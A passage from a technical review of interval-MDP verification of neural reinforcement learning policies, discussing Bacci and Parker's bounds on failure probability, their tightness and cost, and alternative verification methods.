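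The printed proof also uses a single strategy that always picks the piece containing the real state. But a strategy in the IMDP can depend only on the abstract states visited, and two runs through the same abstract states may be in different pieces. The induction above avoids this problem because B takes the maximum over all pieces at every step, which covers both runs.

The theorem therefore holds if the intervals contain the policy's true probabilities. The correct softmax bounds meet this condition, but the printed formula does not.

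## Judging the bound: tightness, cost and alternatives

A sound bound is never too low, but it may be too high to be useful or take too long to compute. Bacci and Parker tested the 2022 method on three control tasks:

- **Bouncing ball:** At each step, the policy either hits a ball with a paddle, at a small cost, or waits. Failure means that the ball stops bouncing. The ball starts at a height between 5 and 9, with a velocity between −1 and 1 in the large start region and between −0.1 and 0 in the small one.
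- **Cruise control:** The policy speeds a car up or slows it down behind another car. Failure means a collision.
- **Inverted pendulum:** The policy pushes a pole left, pushes it right or does nothing. Failure means that the pole tips too far.

They trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities in small steps. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and each verification run was limited to three hours. The table lists the bound on the failure probability and the time it took to build the IMDP. Bacci aligned the faces of the custom template with the policy's boundaries.

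| Task and horizon | φ | Containment check | Rectangles | Octagons | Custom template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small start, 20 steps | 0.1 | yes | 0 (1 min) | 0 (2 min) | – |
| Ball, large start, 20 steps | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 (30 min) | 0 (33 min) | – |
| Ball, large start, 20 steps | 0.1 | no | 0.006 (91 min) | 0 (111 min) | – |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 (29 min) | 0.12 (30 min) | 0.53 (34 min) |
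| Cruise control, 7 steps | 0.5 | no | 0.17 (64 min) | 0.12 (52 min) | 0.16 (48 min) |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 (85 min) | 0.078 (60 min) | 0.47 (70 min) |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | 0.33 | no | 0.040 (176 min) | 0.031 (152 min) | 0.038 (113 min) |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 (71 min) | timeout | – |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | 0.5 | no | 0.057 (69 min) | timeout | – |

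These figures are guarantees only if the code used the correct softmax formula.

### What a lower bound costs

The cruise control results all bound the same worst-case failure probability, so its true value is at most 0.031, the lowest of the bounds. The highest bound, 0.62, is therefore at least 20 times too high. It took 29 minutes to compute, while the bound of 0.031 took 152. If the user tolerates a failure probability of 0.05, only the three runs with φ = 0.33 and no containment check certify the policy.

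With octagons and no check, lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.33 cut the bound from 0.12 to 0.031, but it also raised the number of polyhedra from 2,662 to 7,609 and almost tripled the time.

The containment check cut running time by 29% to 61% in cruise control, but its effect on the bound is hard to predict. With φ = 0.5, it left the octagon bound at 0.12 and raised the rectangle bound from 0.17 to 0.62.

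Octagons never gave a higher bound than rectangles in the runs that finished. Octagons were also faster in cruise control without the check, because they fit the policy better and the method needed fewer of them. In the ball task with the large start region and no check, the method needed fewer octagons than rectangles (13,437 against 18,890) but took 20 minutes longer with octagons. An octagon has twice as many faces as a rectangle, so computing each successor takes twice as many MILPs.

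The effect of the custom template depends on the other settings. In one part of the cruise control state space, Bacci needed 450 rectangles or 334 octagons to keep the probability spread within the threshold, but only 25 polyhedra from the custom template. Without the containment check, this template gave the fastest run at both values of φ, although Bacci writes that it improved neither time nor precision. Its bounds were between those of the other two shapes.

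With the check, the same template gave bounds of 0.47 and 0.53. Bacci attributes this to the template's large polyhedra, which act as sinks because the check merges many small abstract states into them. If some part of a large polyhedron can lead to failure, all the states merged into it take on its high failure probability, even those from which failure is impossible.

Refinement does not correct this, because φ limits only how much the action probabilities vary within an abstract state. Where these probabilities barely change, a very large polyhedron can pass the check, even if it extends close to the failure region. Bacci found the same problem with rectangles in the ball task, where the check produced the bound of 0.63. A smaller φ would help, but it would also split polyhedra far from the failure region. He suggests splitting states according to the gap between the upper and lower bounds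 on their failure probability.

### Why the pendulum stopped at six steps

Every pendulum run with a seven-step horizon timed out, as did the octagon runs with a six-step horizon. Bacci attributes the timeouts to the number of abstract states and slow MILP solving.

Each piece has one successor per action, so with three actions and no merging, a seventh step would roughly triple the work unless many branches end in failure. The six-step run without the check took 69 minutes, so at that rate a seven-step run would take more than three hours. Splitting the successors increases the work further. If every abstract state had two pieces, each step would multiply the number of abstract states by six.

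The containment check reduced the number of distinct polyhedra from 5,436 to 1,494, but the run took two minutes longer and the bound stayed at 0.057. Bacci attributes the unchanged bound to the small size of the abstract states, none of which was large enough to act as a sink.

The pendulum's nonlinear equations also make successors harder to compute. Larger networks would make the MILPs even harder to solve, but no network in the experiments had more than 128 hidden units, so the results don't show how quickly the computation grows with network size.

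### How close the bounds are to the truth

Comparing bounds shows that some are loose, but not that the lowest is tight. The true worst-case failure probability in cruise control could be 0.03 or 0.0001. Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 paper reports a lower bound or a simulated failure rate that would settle this.

A lower bound would have been easy to compute. The worst case over a region is at least as high as the failure probability from any single start state, which can be calculated exactly. With two actions and seven steps, there are only 128 action sequences, and finding their probabilities takes at most 127 evaluations of the network. A computer could do this for a thousand start states in seconds. The highest failure probability found would be a lower bound on the worst case, and the difference between it and 0.031 would be the most the abstraction could be overestimating by.

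The 2022 results show that the true failure probability in the ball task is 0 for both start regions, because octagons gave a bound of 0 for the large region, which contains the small one. The rectangle bound of 0.63 for the large region is therefore entirely error, as is the 0.006 that remained without the check.

A bound of exactly 0, however, is little evidence that the policy is good. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so if any sequence of actions led to failure, the failure probability would be positive. If it is 0, no sequence of hits and waits can stop the ball within 20 steps from the large start region, and an untrained policy would be just as safe there. (The table may also have rounded a very small positive number to 0, in which case failure is very unlikely but possible.) Bacci also identifies low, slow starts outside this region from which the physics of the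 ball makes failure certain under any policy.

The zeros in the 2020 pendulum results were more informative, because a deterministic policy can avoid failure through its own choices.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Suppose a policy has to choose the safe action at each of seven steps, and any other choice causes a failure. With φ = 0.33, the method may accept abstract states where the probability of the safe action lies anywhere in [0.67, 1]. The probability of choosing it all seven times then lies between 0.67⁷ ≈ 0.06 and 1, so the failure bound is 0.94, even if the policy almost always chooses the safe action in the states it visits.

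So the range for a path can grow from 0.33 to 0.94 in seven steps, whereas Bacci's mistaken limit of φᵏ would put it below 0.0005. The correct general limit, k × φ, is 2.31 here, which is uninformative because a probability range can't exceed 1. For this limit to guarantee a range within 0.1 for every seven-step path, φ would have to be about 0.014. Lowering φ only from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the number of octagons from 111 to 573 in Bacci's illustration, which used a bell-shaped function in place of a policy.

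The results are better than this example suggests because failure often takes several unlikely actions. If failure requires three mistakes, each with a probability of at most 0.33, the probability of making all three is at most 0.036. A coarse threshold can therefore give a useful bound when a system recovers from single mistakes, but not when one mistake at any step is enough to cause failure.

The shapes of the abstract states add a separate error. The analysis computes the next step from every state in a successor polyhedron, including the unreachable ones, and encloses the results in another polyhedron. Unreachable states can therefore accumulate from step to step, which is known as the wrapping effect. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a method that tracks the reachable states of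 a network-controlled system. The method's results become more conservative as the horizon grows, and the splitting needed to counter this limits the size of the systems it can handle.

### Methods that avoid analysing the network

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, object that the methods of Bacci and Parker scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. They did not test this, but it is plausible because MILPs can take a long time to solve. Their own method needs only the network's outputs. Starting from one initial state, it runs the network on every state the policy can reach and combines its action probabilities with the environment's transition probabilities. The model checker Storm then calculates the failure probability.

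The result is the exact probability for the model, and the horizon can be unlimited. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker verified a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons. The model had 40,960 states and took about 22 minutes to build and check. Under the policy, the player was certain to hit a falling object eventually. When they assumed instead that the policy always took its most likely action, the calculated probability was 0, so treating a probabilistic policy as deterministic can hide the danger completely.

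This method requires discrete states and actions. For a cart with a continuous position, the user would have to choose a grid and accept the gaps between its points. For a softmax policy, the probability of failure within a given time is more useful than the probability over an unlimited horizon. Such a policy gives every action some chance, so in a finite model where failure always remains possible, it will eventually fail with probability 1.

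Another way to avoid analysing the network is to train it on abstract states, as *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does for probabilistic policies. Zhang explains that the verifier can run a network trained this way directly on an abstract state and needs to over-approximate only the environment.

For a probabilistic policy, this would remove the main reason for using intervals, because all the real states in a region would give the network the same input and each action would have a single probability throughout the region. The errors from enclosing successor states would remain. The user also has to train the policy this way from the start, while Bacci and Parker's method accepts a policy already trained on ordinary states.

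### Tighter and smaller interval models

An IMDP bounds the probability of each successor separately, so it can allow distributions that the real system never produces. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six regions and a random disturbance. From the first region, the system moves to region 5 or 6 with a probability of at least 0.2. Either region alone may receive none of this probability, so both have a lower bound of 0, and the IMDP allows a distribution that gives 0 to both.

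Gracia and Lahijanian's alternative to an IMDP assigns a fixed probability to a set of successors and then makes the worst-case choice within the set. They prove that this gives tighter guarantees than an IMDP for the same division of the states and disturbances. They designed it for constructing controllers for systems with random disturbances whose distribution is known.

Grouping successors into sets would probably help less with neural policies. In Bacci and Parker's model, an action already leads to a whole polyhedron, and the worst-case choice then selects one of its pieces. The intervals come from variation in the policy's own probabilities, so grouping would not narrow them.

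*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the model by storing separate probabilities for each state variable instead of one for every combination of values. In experiments, this used up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary IMDP and raised the guaranteed probability of meeting the specification by up to 25 percentage points. The method estimates the probabilities from observed transitions, so its guarantees hold with a stated confidence. It assumes that the user knows a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour changes with the state, and that independent noise affects each variable.

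The independence assumption does not fit a policy that chooses actions at random. In the cartpole task, each push changes both the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity, so a random choice between "left" and "right" affects the two together. Treating them as independent would allow combinations that neither push can produce.

### Doing without an environment model

All of Bacci and Parker's guarantees depend on the function E that the user supplies. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) argue that methods based on an abstracted MDP need an accurate model of the environment, and that learning one becomes infeasible as environments grow more complex. Bacci and Parker don't learn E, but a user who can't write it down has the same problem.

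Prashant and Easwaran instead run the policy many times and use the results to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of unsafe behaviour. These bounds hold only with a chosen level of confidence. They also rely on the sampled runs being representative of those after deployment. A worst-case guarantee for every start state does not require this assumption.

### Refinement guided by failures

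*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of the 2022 method, which provides no lower bound and refines abstract states without regard to failure. The newer method covers unlimited time and groups states by whether they satisfy linear conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. It starts with only the condition that defines failure.

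The method computes the highest failure probability in this abstraction, which is an upper bound, and collects the most likely abstract paths to failure. A solver then checks whether the policy can follow these paths from a common start state. If it can, their total probability is a lower bound on the true worst case. The method refines the abstraction only where the policy can't follow the paths, by adding conditions that separate the states it had wrongly grouped together.

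Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. With limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, the method brought the upper and lower bounds to within 0.05 of each other for half of them. In a task of stacking four blocks that sometimes fall onto the table, it took 18 seconds to place the worst-case failure probability between 0.37 and 0.41 for a policy with layers of 16 units. For a policy with layers of 64 units, it took about two hours to reach a range of 0.17 to 0.19. On a package delivery task, however, the method only narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 1 for all four policies.

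They also translated the networks and environments into the input languages of five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Only one run, in Storm, finished across all 32 policies and every configuration they tried. This supports Bacci and Parker's decision to analyse the network with separate tools and give PRISM only the resulting finite model.

The policies in these tests are deterministic, and the randomness comes from the environment, so the setting is closer to MOSAIC's than to that of the 2022 work. The state variables must be whole numbers within fixed limits, and Vinzent and colleagues leave continuous states for future work.
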